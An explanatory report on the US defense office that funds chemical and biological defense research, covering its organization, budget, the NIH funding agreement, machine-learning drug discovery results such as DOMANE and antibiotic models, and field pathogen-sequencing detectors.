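# The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's Joint Science and Technology Office for Chemical and Biological Defense

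## What the office does, who directs it and how it is funded

The Joint Science and Technology Office for Chemical and Biological Defense (JSTO) manages the US military's early research on defenses against chemical and biological weapons. It pays government laboratories, universities and companies to develop detectors, diagnostics, protective gear, drugs, vaccines and software that gives early warning of disease. A growing share of the work uses machine learning, for example to search for new drugs or to detect infections from wearable device readings.

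The office has two identities. On the organization chart of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the US defense agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, it is the Chemical and Biological Technologies Department. The same staff also act as science manager for the Chemical and Biological Defense Program (CBDP), which DTRA describes as a Pentagon-wide effort to develop and acquire defenses for missions from combat to emergencies at home. Roughly speaking, DTRA employs the people, and the CBDP sets their priorities and pays for the research. (The Department of Defense now uses the name Department of War. Older documents have the older name.)

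This arrangement stems from a 1993 law (50 USC 1522), which Congress passed after the 1991 Gulf War exposed shortages of protective equipment. Until then, the Army, Navy and Air Force each budgeted for their own chemical and biological defense. The law requires the Secretary to make a single office on the Secretary's staff responsible for coordinating the whole program, medical and non-medical. It also requires a separate budget account for the program and bars the services from including these requests in their own budgets. Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary of war whose office covers nuclear deterrence as well as chemical and biological defense, now has the coordinating role. JSTO dates from 2003, when the Pentagon reorganized the program and gave requirements, research and acquisition to separate offices.

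### From a stated need to a fielded product

An example from DTRA's *Inherently Disruptive*, the office's older promotional eBook, helps show how the three parts fit together. JSTO funded researchers who were attaching chemical groups to cyclodextrins, the ring-shaped molecules that make household air fresheners work, so that the rings would capture a nerve agent or an opioid inside the body and break it down.

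A drug of this kind begins as a written statement of what the forces need, prepared by the Joint Requirements Office, part of the Joint Staff. For a nerve agent treatment, the office might specify how soon after exposure it has to work or how long it has to keep in a hot vehicle. JSTO turns the need into research topics, chooses and funds teams, and reviews their results. If a candidate performs well, JSTO hands it to the Capability Program Executive for Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Defense (CPE CBRND), formerly JPEO-CBRND. CPE CBRND manages the later trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval, and buys the product for the services. Texas Biomed (2026), a research institute in San Antonio that signed an agreement with CPE CBRND in July, describes it as the manager of the nation's investments in diagnostics and medical countermeasures for these threats. A medical countermeasure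 is a drug, vaccine, antibody or diagnostic for use against a chemical or biological agent.

In any system that separates research from acquisition, a project can succeed scientifically and still stop at the handoff because the acquisition office has no money for it or the stated need has changed. A promising result announced by JSTO is therefore weak evidence that troops will ever use the product.

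The Pentagon tracks progress along this path with technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale from 1 to 9. Level 1 is the observation of a basic principle, level 3 a proof of concept, and level 4 a component that works in the laboratory. By level 6 a prototype has worked in conditions like those of real use, and by level 7 in an actual operational setting. In a DTRA (2026) chart, level 8 is testing and demonstration of the complete system, and level 9 is a system "proven in ops". Drugs and vaccines have their own version of the scale, on which level 6 corresponds roughly to a first safety trial in people and level 8 to regulatory approval.

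A computer model that picks out promising molecules ranks near the bottom of the scale, however accurate it is, until someone has made and tested the molecules.

The office's two standing calls for proposals use the same scale. One covers research at levels 1 to 4 and the other covers levels 3 to 6, so they overlap at the stage where a laboratory finding starts to become a device or a drug candidate. The Pentagon can also fund research and prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside most federal procurement rules. These agreements let a company negotiate intellectual property and accounting terms that an ordinary contract would fix, and they appeal to firms that do no other government work. They also tend to leave fewer public records.

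### Who runs it

Robert Kristovich directed the office as of January 2026, under James Petro, the head of DTRA's research directorate. The staff work at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. DTRA's slides from that month show four divisions:

- **Medical** develops vaccines, drugs and diagnostics, for threats inside the body.
- **Physical** develops ways to detect, identify and mitigate threats outside the body.
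- **Enabling** produces the data and basic knowledge that the others draw on, such as how an agent behaves.
- **Research Operations** handles planning, budgets, contracts, policy and staff.

The second division's name is "Physical" on one of the slides but "Protection" on another and in DTRA's fact sheet *Research & Development (RD) Directorate* (2025).

The eBook describes an older structure with eight divisions. It is undated but includes a photograph from November 2019 of Kristovich's predecessor, Ronald Hann. Three of the divisions handled detection and diagnostics, vaccines and therapeutics, and protective gear and hazard mitigation. The others were Advanced and Emerging Threat, Digital Battlespace Management, Warfighter Integration, a Research Center of Excellence, and Strategic Communication and Outreach. (The table of contents lists Research Operations instead of Strategic Communication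 and Outreach.) Detectors and diagnostics used to share a division, but the new structure puts tests on patients' blood under Medical and sensors that sample the air under Physical. No division in the new structure has "digital" in its name, so the office's work on AI is probably spread across the divisions according to what each model is for.

The size of the office is harder to establish because the fact sheet's figures cover DTRA's entire research directorate, which also works on nuclear detection and on weapons against buried bunkers. The fact sheet lists 392 military personnel and federal civilians in the directorate and 165 technologies handed over to customers since fiscal year 2022.

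In 2012 the National Research Council, at the Pentagon's request, reviewed which scientific capabilities the program needed and which it should keep in-house. Work with live agents is the clearest candidate for keeping in-house, since few universities or companies can lawfully hold sarin or have the containment for Ebola. The case for keeping computing in-house is much weaker, because most of the talent and nearly all of the leading models are outside government. However, the review came before almost all of the machine-learning work, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the program had still not fully identified the laboratories and other infrastructure it required, years after setting itself the task. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon put one body in charge of doing so.

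### The money

Because of the 1993 law, JSTO's research money appears in the federal budget under the CBDP, not DTRA. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the official list of every military research line, uses codes ending in BP for CBDP lines, including those that fund JSTO, and codes ending in BR for DTRA's own research, which is mostly on countering weapons of mass destruction.

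Three of the Chemical and Biological Defense Program's budget lines fund science and technology. Basic research expands knowledge without aiming at a particular product, applied research addresses a known military need, and advanced technology development builds and tests prototypes.

| CBDP budget line ($ millions) | FY2025 actual | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 37.0 | 28.2 | 27.4 |
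| Applied research | 223.8 | 204.1 | 207.2 |
| Advanced technology development | 230.2 | 241.0 | 310.3 |
| Sum of the three | 491.0 | 473.3 | 544.9 |
| All CBDP research and development | 1,200.6 | 1,118.0 | 1,370.3 |

The request for 2027 would raise the three lines together by about 15 percent. Nearly all of the increase, $69 million out of $72 million, is for advanced technology development, while basic research would shrink slightly after falling by almost a quarter the year before. Funding for demonstration and validation, the next stage, where CPE CBRND's kind of work begins, would grow faster still, from $267 million to $391 million. By these figures, the program is putting its new money into projects that are close to becoming products.

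These figures do not show JSTO's own budget, because the R-1 lists money by program and type of research, not by managing office. The $473 million for 2026 includes the funding for JSTO's projects, but other parts of the CBDP may draw on the same three lines. Most of the money may well pass through JSTO, since its job is this kind of research, but its share cannot be determined from the R-1.

### Known agents and unknown ones

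For most of its history, the program worked from lists of agents, such as anthrax, smallpox and the nerve agents, that analysts judged an adversary might hold. The Pentagon ranked the agents, and researchers looked for a separate vaccine, drug or detector for each. The lists had to be kept current, but GAO found in 2014 that the Pentagon was not using its own process for annually updating its biological threat priorities.

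The program has since moved toward "threat-agnostic" defense, which means developing tools that should work against agents nobody has identified in advance. A detector might read all the genetic material in a sample, while an older one checks for ten particular germs. A drug might strengthen the body's own response or block something that a whole family of viruses needs. Gas masks have always been threat-agnostic to a degree, since a good filter stops many different substances.

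The main argument for the change is that a new drug or vaccine normally takes years to develop, while an adversary who can alter a microbe or toxin with modern tools may need much less time to switch to something off the list. Unlisted threats can also emerge naturally just as fast. *Inherently Disruptive* makes a version of this argument, warning that synthetic biology and similar technologies may make advanced agents easier to produce and use. The preference extends beyond the military. PHEMCE (2026), the interagency group that plans federal spending on medical countermeasures, reports that its members favor multi-threat or threat-agnostic technologies where possible. But at least for now, threat-agnostic research adds to the work on traditional threats rather than replacing it. In the same budget forecast, PHEMCE attributes the costs mainly to maintaining defenses against those threats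 while also preparing for new ones, and it projects a $33.5 billion shortfall over five years if funding stays at the level proposed for 2026.

It is also harder to prove that a drug for unknown threats works. A developer can test an anthrax drug against anthrax, but can only test a drug for unknown threats against a range of known ones and argue that the results will apply to unknown ones. This complicates approval, because the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs for named uses.

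*Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) questions the scenarios behind the policy, arguing that hypothetical attacks, especially with AI-enabled bioweapons, have drawn attention away from what states are doing now, such as Russia's use of the chemical chloropicrin in Ukraine and the Chinese military's rethinking of biological warfare. It warns that leaders who "prioritize latent potentialities of emerging technology over current trends" risk being unprepared for a real incident.

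They partly blame lost expertise. Congress ended an annual report on counterproliferation programs in 2013, the Pentagon closed DTRA's Threat Reduction Advisory Committee in 2019, and a yearly conference that brought policy and technical staff together stopped after 2023. They say that once these were gone, people from adjacent fields with vivid scenarios came to dominate the discussion. They do not expect new money or revived offices in the current political climate. They ask for better-defined collaboration with companies and researchers, and for officials to make more use of data on current weapons trends in their decisions.

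The criticism is aimed at unconventional-weapons policy as a whole, and it applies unevenly to the research JSTO funds. It is strongest against a project whose only justification is one imagined weapon. It is weaker against threat-agnostic tools, which are designed not to depend on any single scenario. A sequencer that can identify an engineered virus, for example, can also identify the cause of an ordinary outbreak. Priorities are still a question, though, because these general-purpose tools compete for the same budget lines as protection against older weapons. A soldier exposed to chloropicrin, which dates from the First World War, needs a mask that fits and a detector that can detect it.

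### The NIH agreement

An arrangement that became public in September 2026 could bring the program far more money than its own research lines provide. The National Institutes of Health's (NIH) *Interagency Agreement* (2026) is a ten-year arrangement between NIH, the main US funder of medical research, and Kadlec's office at the Pentagon. Its stated purpose is to let NIH transfer funds to that office, which would then award contracts and grants to develop countermeasures against pandemic influenza, emerging infections, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The agreement lists therapeutics, diagnostics and protective equipment. It does not mention vaccines, though a clause on "other medical countermeasures" could cover them.

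The agreement does not itself transfer any money. For each piece of work, NIH has to place an order with a cost estimate and transfer the funds before the Pentagon awards a contract. NIH makes the final decision on requirements for products meant for civilians, and Kadlec's office does so for products meant for troops. The agreement runs until September 30, 2036, unless either side withdraws with 180 days' notice.

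Democrats in Congress objected at once. Representative Rosa DeLauro discovered the agreement and called for its immediate termination, according to *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota. Senator Patty Murray warned that a large part of the budget of NIH's infectious-disease institute could go to other uses. In a statement from the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, DeLauro added that Congress already funds the Pentagon's countermeasure programs and that the Pentagon does not need NIH's money for them. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, replied that the institute would lead the work and that all of it would fit NIH's public health mission.

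In *USANCA's Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense*, Mauroni (2026) calls the agreement unusual. He writes that Congress resents the executive branch moving money that lawmakers gave to a particular agency, and that the Pentagon and the health department already had an agreement to collaborate on countermeasures. He also finds pandemic influenza an odd task for the CBDP, because Kadlec had reportedly wanted to keep the program out of public health. An NIH official reportedly said the deal was meant to avoid the impression that NIH does biodefense research. Mauroni finds that ludicrous, since developing countermeasures for the national stockpile is a good reason for NIH to do such research. He suspects the agreement was made because the CBDP needs money and the administration dislikes NIH.

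The agreement contains no figure. Mauroni, relying on press reports, writes that NIH was looking to move $1.9 billion and that the sum later fell to $700 million. Even $700 million exceeds the whole 2027 request for the CBDP's three science and technology lines, and $1.9 billion exceeds the request for all of its research and development. It is uncertain whether any such sum will move. Tom Cole, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, stated on September 4 in the committee's *Cole Corrects Democrat Falsehoods on Interagency Transfers* (2026) that "not one dollar" had gone from NIH to the Department of War. Four days later, Edwards (2026) reported in *DOW, NIH Ink Agreement to Advance Medical Countermeasures Development* that the two sides had signed.

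The agreement mentions neither JSTO nor DTRA. It leaves the purchasing to a "Joint Project Manager" under the direction of Kadlec's office. That title comes from the acquisition side of the program, which is consistent with Mauroni's account that the money would go through CPE CBRND. But one of the Pentagon's listed duties, to mature new technologies for detection, threat assessment and physical protection, sounds like JSTO's work. Whether JSTO would receive any of the money depends on orders that NIH has not yet placed.

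## Laboratory and computational studies of drugs and vaccines

The office funds machine learning in drug research mainly to save time, because new agents can appear faster than treatments for them. Campbell de Baustista and Smith (2026) write in *Accelerating Medical Countermeasure Capabilities via Capability Portfolio Management (CPM) and Adaptive Acquisitions*, an article from CPE CBRND, that a medical countermeasure usually takes more than five years to develop and field, and that the threat may have changed by then. A model can rank millions of molecules before a chemist orders any of them, though it cannot replace clinical trials.

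### Which steps a model shortens

The work starts with training data, usually a list of molecules with a measured result for each, such as whether it stopped a bacterium from growing. A model learns which structural features correlate with that result and then scores untested molecules. Researchers take the highest-scoring molecules, drop any that look toxic or hard to make, and buy or synthesize the rest. Tests on cells or purified proteins usually eliminate most of these.

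Drug candidates that pass earlier tests are then tested in animals, where many fail because the body breaks the drug down too quickly or because the effective dose is poisonous. Results from ordinary mice can also be misleading, and DTRA's eBook describes a colony of "humanized" mice that the office supported for screening early treatments for nerve agent poisoning. Human trials come last and test for safety, then benefit. Exposing volunteers to a nerve agent would be unethical, so for threats of this kind the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can accept animal studies as evidence that a drug works, though it still requires safety data from people.

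A computational model shortens the initial search for candidates and may reduce the number of laboratory tests. It does little to speed up animal and human testing or manufacturing. Starting from an approved drug can save more time than any model, since doctors already know how people tolerate it at normal doses.

The history of Ervebo, the first Ebola vaccine to win FDA approval, suggests that much of the delay in developing a vaccine can come after discovery. The office funded part of Ervebo's early development. Canadian government scientists made the vaccine without machine learning, from a livestock virus that carries one Ebola protein, and by 2005 they and US Army colleagues had shown that it protected monkeys. Large-scale human testing began only during the West African epidemic of 2014. In Guinea the next year, researchers vaccinated the contacts of Ebola patients either immediately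 or 21 days later. Nobody among the 2,108 people in the immediate group fell ill more than ten days after vaccination, compared with 10 cases among the 1,429 in the delayed group. The FDA approved Ervebo in December 2019. A model that found the same vaccine a year sooner would have made little difference, because a working candidate already existed nine years before large-scale human trials.

### DOMANE and its COVID-19 drugs

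The office's plan for joining these steps into one system is called DOMANE. DTRA's *Discovery of Medical Countermeasures Against Novel Entities* (2019), the strategy paper that gives the program its name, lays out a sequence for dealing with an unfamiliar agent. Teams first work out how the agent harms the body, then choose a drug target, and then look for a drug that acts on it. They would use miniature human tissues grown in the laboratory, electron microscopes that show the shape of frozen proteins, and software that predicts how a molecule fits a protein. The plan was to practice on familiar threats, build up data, and have the system ready for a crisis. According to the paper, the system would produce candidates ready for preclinical and clinical development "in months, not decades".

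In practice DOMANE concentrated on approved drugs. DTRA's video library describes it as an initiative that uses AI to quickly identify combinations of them. In *DTRA's Therapeutic Arm Latches on to FDA-approved and Affordable Drugs* (Gardner 2021), David Hone, then chief scientist of the office's vaccines and therapeutics division, explained that the team sought combinations because it believed no single drug would be completely effective against a new disease. For example, one drug might attack a virus while another calms the inflammation it causes. The pool held about 7,500 drugs, or roughly 28 million possible pairs, which is more than any laboratory could test, so some kind of computer ranking is hard to avoid.

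COVID-19 arrived within weeks of the strategy paper. Gardner reports that by February 2021 DOMANE had identified three drugs for trials to complement the modest effect of remdesivir: famotidine (a heartburn medicine), celecoxib (an anti-inflammatory painkiller), and ivermectin (an antiparasitic). DTRA had invested in remdesivir earlier, originally to treat Ebola. Ivermectin later failed to help COVID-19 patients in several large randomized trials.

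Famotidine has the best-documented history of the three. Gardner does not explain how DOMANE chose it, but Malone, Tisdall and colleagues (2021) describe in *COVID-19* how they chose the same drug. Their software ranked licensed drugs by how well each seemed to fit the active site of a protein-cutting enzyme the virus needs. Chemists inspected the best fits, and the team then compared side effects, drug interactions and safe doses. Famotidine repeatedly came out near the top.

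The predicted fit turned out to be wrong, since the enzyme kept working when Malone and colleagues added famotidine to it. Famotidine also failed to stop the virus from infecting monkey cells, although remdesivir and hydroxychloroquine did in the same test. A separate laboratory study, *Famotidine inhibits toll-like receptor 3-mediated inflammatory signaling in SARS-CoV-2 infection*, likewise found no effect on viral replication. Malone and colleagues had expected that the prediction might fail, since they estimated that only about 20 percent of such predictions succeed. They proposed instead that famotidine might dampen a harmful immune reaction through its ordinary action, blocking a histamine receptor. An article on the site of HDIAC, a Pentagon information center, then credited DOMANE with "significant progress" in explaining how famotidine can help treat COVID-19, although trials still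 had to determine whether it did help.

The main test was I-SPY COVID, a trial that DTRA funded along with drug companies and other backers. *Report of the first seven agents in the I-SPY COVID trial* (Files, Aggarwal and colleagues) describes a design meant to screen drugs quickly. Patients who needed at least six liters of oxygen a minute received remdesivir and the steroid dexamethasone, and the trial randomly assigned some of them to an additional treatment. Patients and doctors knew which treatments were being given. To succeed, a treatment had to show a large benefit.

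Thirty patients received famotidine and celecoxib together, and Clinical Trials Arena, a trade publication, gives the number of controls as 36. Those given the drugs recovered at about half the rate of the controls (a hazard ratio of 0.5, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.28 to 0.90). Their estimated death rate was higher, with a ratio of 1.67, but the interval ran from 0.79 to 3.58, so the drugs may have had no effect on deaths. The trial's monitoring committee stopped this arm for potential harm. None of the other six treatments met the standard for success either.

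Two further trials, run by the contractor Leidos, could have shown whether the pair worked better in other patients. The larger one compared it with a placebo in newly infected people at home. According to its registry entry, *A Virtual Phase 2 Randomized, Placebo-controlled, Double-blind Study*, Leidos planned to enroll 1,318 people, 659 per group. The trial enrolled four between December 2021 and July 2022, then stopped because of low recruitment. The other study, in hospital patients, never enrolled anyone, and the trial directory trials.co lists it as withdrawn.

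Results from thirty very ill patients cannot establish whether the drugs help in a mild, early infection. Some evidence for famotidine alone comes from *Oral famotidine versus placebo in non-hospitalised patients with COVID-19*, a randomized trial in which patients took 80 milligrams three times a day for two weeks. The trial missed its main endpoint, though 14 of the 16 symptoms improved faster with the drug. The evidence on DOMANE's combination consists of one arm stopped for possible harm and two trials that produced no usable result. The program moved quickly from a list of drugs to a human trial, which was part of what it had promised, but largely because it used drugs already sold in pharmacies.

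The office still prefers such drugs. DTRA's *Project Description/Statement of Objectives*, a 2024 solicitation for treatments against viral and bacterial threats, calls combinations of FDA-approved products "low-hanging fruit". In line with the threat-agnostic policy, it gives priority to oral, broad-spectrum, repurposed drugs. Most awards would end with a small-animal test and are expected to last no more than three years. The solicitation does not ask for machine learning.

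### Antibiotics and molecular docking

The strongest laboratory results from the office's investments in AI are in antibiotics. DTRA's *The Pivotal Role of Basic Research in Fostering Innovation* (2023) describes the agency's support for a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) group that first studied how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics and then used deep learning to look for new ones. The group's best-known paper, which Jonathan Stokes and colleagues published in the journal *Cell* in 2020, gives enough detail to calculate a hit rate.

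The researchers exposed the bacterium *E. coli* to 2,335 molecules, mostly approved drugs and natural products, and found that 120 of them, or 5 percent, stopped it from growing. They used the results to train a neural network that represents a molecule as atoms connected by bonds. They then used the model to rank about 6,100 compounds that had already been through some drug development. Of the 99 top-ranked compounds they tested, 51 stopped *E. coli* from growing, compared with two of the 63 they tested from the bottom of the ranking. One of the effective compounds was halicin, a former candidate diabetes drug, which later treated infections in mice.

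The team next scored 107 million molecules from an online library and tested 23. Eight stopped at least one species of bacteria, a hit rate of 35 percent. The 5 percent in the training set is a generous comparison, since that set included known antibiotics and a random sample of the 107 million would probably have done worse. (DTRA's article runs the two searches together, so that halicin seems to come from the pool of more than 100 million.)

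Hit rates vary widely from problem to problem. The MIT group and its partners tested 240 compounds against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a common cause of severe infections in troops wounded in Iraq and Afghanistan, and nine of them, or about 4 percent, worked. One of these, abaucin, controlled wound infections in mice.

The same group has since moved from searching libraries to designing molecules. In a study published in August 2025, again with some DTRA funding, its models generated more than 36 million candidates. Chemists made 24 of them, and seven had selective antibacterial activity. Two reduced infections in mice, one with drug-resistant gonorrhea and the other with the hospital infection MRSA. None of the compounds from this research, including halicin, is an approved drug.

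An antibiotic model of this kind predicts whether a molecule will work, but not how. Docking models predict where a molecule will sit on a protein and in what position. *DiffDock* (Corso, Stärk and colleagues, 2022), which describes one such model, also from MIT, acknowledges DOMANE funding. Older docking programs try many positions and score each one, which is slow. Earlier neural networks predicted a single position, and when two were plausible they tended to predict an average of the two, which could leave atoms overlapping.

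DiffDock works like an image generator. In training, the researchers add random noise to known positions of molecules and teach the network to remove it. The network can change only what can vary in a real molecule: its location (three numbers), its orientation (three more) and the twist around each rotatable bond. To make a prediction, the program starts from random positions and refines them step by step. A second model then ranks the results by how likely each is to be right.

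On a standard set of protein structures, DiffDock's top-ranked prediction was within two ångströms of the true position 38 percent of the time. (An ångström is about the size of an atom.) The rate was 23 percent for the best conventional program and 20 percent for the best earlier neural network. In the third of cases with the highest confidence scores, DiffDock's success rate was 83 percent. It fell to 22 percent on computer-predicted protein structures, though earlier methods reached only about 10 percent. The test on predicted structures is closer to the office's problem, since nobody is likely to have a laboratory structure for every protein that matters to a new agent. Corso and others reported in 2024 that accuracy also dropped sharply on binding sites unlike those in the training data.

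All of these were computer tests, and a correct position does not show that a molecule binds strongly or has a useful effect. Later work has partly addressed both limitations. In June 2025, a team that included some of DiffDock's developers released Boltz-2, which also estimates binding strength. Its estimates are nearly as accurate as those from physics simulations that take about a thousand times longer. In October 2025, researchers at MIT and in Stokes's laboratory at McMaster University published a study in which DiffDock predicted that a new antibiotic candidate, enterololin, targets a set of proteins that help build a bacterium's outer membrane. Laboratory experiments, including tests on bacteria that had evolved resistance, supported the prediction.

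### BioAutoMATED

Few biologists can build models like these themselves. BioAutoMATED is a free program meant to do most of that work for them. Brownell, in *Now, every biologist can use machine learning*, traces it to a lunch conversation at Harvard's Wyss Institute. DTRA was one of several funders.

The user supplies a spreadsheet of sequences, each with a measured result. The sequences can be DNA, RNA, protein fragments or glycans, the chains of sugars found on cell surfaces. The program cleans the data, turns each sequence into numbers and runs three existing search tools (Valeri, Soenksen and colleagues, 2023, *BioAutoMATED*). AutoKeras and DeepSwarm try different neural networks. TPOT tries simpler methods, such as collections of decision trees, which often suit small datasets better. Each tool adjusts its models' settings and reports scores in the same format, so the user can compare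 them.

The program can also retrain on scrambled sequences to check whether letter order matters, and on smaller samples to show whether more data would help. It can highlight the parts of a sequence that most affect the prediction and propose new sequences with a desired property.

Valeri and colleagues tested it on published datasets for which specialists had already built models by hand:

| Prediction task | Sequences | Measure | BioAutoMATED | Hand-built model |
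|---|---|---|---|---|
| How efficiently *E. coli* makes protein from a given RNA start site | about 276,000 | R² | 0.867 | 0.927 |
| Whether an antibody fragment binds the eye drug ranibizumab | 67,769 | AUROC | 0.868 | 0.960 |
| Whether a glycan provokes the human immune system | 1,320 | Accuracy | 92.7% | 92% |
| Whether an RNA sensor responds to its trigger | 91,534 | AUROC | 0.925 | about 0.85 |

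R² is the share of the variation that a model explains. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

The automatic models did worse than the hand-built ones on the first two tasks, about as well on the third and better on the fourth. Brownell's article, on the Wyss Institute's own website, says that the protein-production model performed as well as an expert's, which is slightly more favorable than the paper's account. But the automatic version took much less effort, with 26.5 minutes of searching and ten lines of user input, compared with more than 750 lines of code for the hand-built version. That saving mattered more in 2023 than it does now, when a biologist can ask a general-purpose AI system to write the code.

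Results were worse where data were scarce. In a test of classifying glycans by the type of organism they came from, the best model scored 0.895 for bacteria, with 5,856 examples, but 0.351 for viruses, with 149 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Scores in this field can also overstate how well a model will perform on data unlike its training data. *aMLProt*, which presents a similar tool for proteins, warns that a random split of biological data can cause this by putting close relatives in both the training and test sets.

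DTRA's *Bioautomated* (2024) presents the program as a way to develop countermeasures against new threats quickly, but names no drug or vaccine that has come from the program. Valeri and colleagues leave their newly designed sequences for others to test in the laboratory. The sensor task is closer to diagnostics than to treatment.

### The data problem

The office identified a shortage of usable data before most of this work began. In October 2019 it brought 90 government scientists together to plan its use of AI in drug discovery. *A New Road to Rapid Drug Discovery* (2020), its account of the meeting, reports that there were no standards for collecting, preparing or storing data for these models. Projects also defined the same things differently. If one laboratory counts an animal as protected when it survives for a week and another when it never falls ill, a model trained on data from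 both will partly learn the difference in definitions. DOMANE's strategy paper added that AI lacked the large datasets needed to predict drugs.

The remedy was to hold further workshops to standardize data collection and research assumptions across projects as far as possible, while DOMANE produced new data. Progress seems to have been slow. DTRA's *Meeting of the Minds* (2021) reports that government laboratories were already proposing ambitious projects, such as an AI model of the innate immune system, at a planning workshop in January 2021. But in August 2024, DTRA's *Data Science for Chemical and Biological Defense* (2024) still described reliable use of the program's data as a challenge. It reported that early AI projects had exposed "fundamental challenges" in applying the technology to chemical and biological data. The office had held another workshop and was calling for a common framework,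 though it accepted that no single approach would suit everything.

The antibiotic work suggests that the consistency of data may matter more than the amount. Stokes and colleagues needed only 2,335 molecules, all tested for the same effect on the same bacterium. The office could pay for more experiments like this, which may be easier than reconciling decades of records from laboratories that never planned to share them. Such experiments would be expensive for the most dangerous agents.

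### The risk of misuse

Models that predict harm to the body help chemists discard dangerous drug candidates, but someone could also misuse the predictions to cause harm. This "dual-use" problem affects decisions about which data and models to publish. Developing a weapon from a prediction would still take much more work, for some of the same reasons that developing a drug does.

Since 2012, US policy has required federal agencies to review certain life-science research for dual-use risks. The original rules covered experiments with listed microbes and toxins, so a purely computational project could fall outside them. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a revision of the later version of the policy. The office's public accounts of its AI work contain little about dual-use risks. DOMANE's strategy paper discusses dual-use technology as something adversaries may exploit but does not describe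 any review of the program's own models.

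## Field trials of detectors and diagnostics

Soldiers can try a new sensor years before a comparable drug reaches its first safety trial, so much of the public evidence on the office's detectors and diagnostics comes from military exercises. Detectors find an agent in the environment, such as nerve agent vapor in the air or anthrax spores on a vehicle, while diagnostics find an agent or its effects in a person. The same machine can sometimes do both, but errors have different consequences. A false alarm from an air sensor can force a whole unit to wear masks, while a false diagnosis may lead to one patient getting the wrong drug.

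Most military tests for germs detect one known target. The standard method is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), in which short pieces of DNA called primers attach to a sequence found only in the target organism, and an enzyme copies the stretch between them. Each cycle roughly doubles the number of copies, so PCR can detect a few molecules in a large sample. But a PCR test for anthrax will be negative for a patient with plague. Untargeted metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in the sample, and software then identifies the organisms it came from.

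### From a sample to an identification

To sequence a blood, soil or air sample, an operator first breaks open the cells and viruses in it and extracts their DNA and RNA. The operator copies any RNA into DNA and attaches short tags that the sequencer needs. The sequencer produces up to millions of "reads", each the sequence of one fragment. Software discards low-quality reads and, in a patient's sample, those that match the human genome. It compares the rest with a library of sequences from known organisms and reports an organism if enough reads match it.

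A person still has to judge what the report means. *Assessment of Sequencing for Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Diagnostics, Detection, and Actionability*, by Bradburne, Player and colleagues, reports that nearly every metagenomic sample contains reads that match some pathogen. Many of these reads come from dead organisms or from harmless relatives of the pathogen. The anthrax bacterium, for example, has close relatives in ordinary soil.

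In 2019 DTRA asked their institution, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, when the military should use each method. The team added four agents to human blood and serum, at concentrations meant to resemble those in sick patients: the anthrax bacterium, vaccinia (a relative of smallpox), Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus and a hantavirus. PCR found all four with no false positives, in about four hours and for $420 in materials. Four sequencing methods took 88 to 107 hours and cost between $1,730 and $3,069. The best of them missed the hantavirus, which tends to be scarce in blood, and two others missed vaccinia. Three control samples with no added agent came back positive. (The text credits all four methods with finding anthrax, but the results table shows a positive for only one.)

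Bradburne and colleagues recommend PCR when medics suspect a particular agent, and sequencing when they do not know what to look for. At the time, the Food and Drug Administration had not approved this kind of sequencing to diagnose infections.

Field sequencing has since become much faster. The DTRA-sponsored Far-Forward Advanced Sequencing Technology program (F-FAST) used a handheld sequencer and a database of about 5,000 organisms. In February 2024, special operations soldiers tried the system near Fox, Alaska, in temperatures as low as –25°F. They used body heat to keep the chemicals from freezing, and at first they let in air bubbles that spoiled the results. Bradburne and colleagues write that the soldiers were getting the expected results by the last two days, but do not show the data.

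The U.S. Army's *Identifying Pathogens in the Field with F-FAST* describes how the developers also replaced pipettes with syringes and cut the number of steps. By June 2026 the system could identify a pathogen in under 30 minutes, according to Pasquini's *Joint Service Program Delivers Genetic Intelligence for the Modern Battlefield* (2026). Neither account gives an error rate. F-FAST has closed, and CPE CBRND now runs its successor as a program of record (an established acquisition program), a transition at which other projects stall. In 2024, CPE CBRND, then known as JPEO-CBRND, called untargeted sequencing "not ready for prime time yet" because of its cost, speed and difficulty of analysis.

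### SPADES

The office's main example of machine learning in this process is SPADES, a program that identifies organisms from sequencing data. Bunja (2026) writes in *The Shield and The Spear*, an article from the office's news service, that SPADES combines a curated database of unique signatures with machine learning to identify unknowns quickly. The article does not explain what the machine learning does.

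Los Alamos National Laboratory's public code page for *SPADES* describes a program with the same short name and purpose. It is probably the same project, although the page does not name DTRA. The program relies on GOTTCHA2, an identification tool with its own signature database. A signature is a stretch of DNA found in one species or strain and in none of the others the database's builders compared. A read that matches a signature is therefore much better evidence that a particular organism is present than a read that matches a gene shared by hundreds of bacteria.

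The program cuts long reads into pieces of 150 letters and aligns them with the signatures. For each organism it calculates how many reads matched, how closely, how much of the signature they covered and how evenly they were spread. By default it reports a species at 95 percent similarity and a strain at 99 percent. Evenness helps because an organism that is present tends to leave reads across its whole genome, while reads clustered in one spot may match by chance. The program then marks the known human pathogens and produces an interactive report for a person to review. It needs only four processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, so a good laptop could run it in the field.

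These steps all use matching, counting and fixed cutoffs rather than machine learning. The office may have a version with a trained model that Los Alamos has not released. A natural use for such a model would be to estimate, from the composition of reads that match no signature, what kind of organism they came from.

Neither Bunja nor Los Alamos gives an accuracy figure for SPADES, but studies using GOTTCHA2 provide some indirect evidence. *Comparing variability in diagnosis of upper respiratory tract infections in patients*, which used GOTTCHA2 alongside PanGIA, an earlier tool that DTRA supported, describes GOTTCHA2 as more specific and PanGIA as more sensitive, so GOTTCHA2 should raise fewer false alarms but miss more infections. Real samples can also give GOTTCHA2 few reads to match. In *Metagenomic sequencing detects viruses and bacteria in a cross-sectional clinical cohort*, a study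 of feverish patients in Nigeria, none of the disease-causing bacteria that remained after filtering had more than 20 matching reads in any sample. With so few reads, a small change in the cutoff can turn a positive into a negative.

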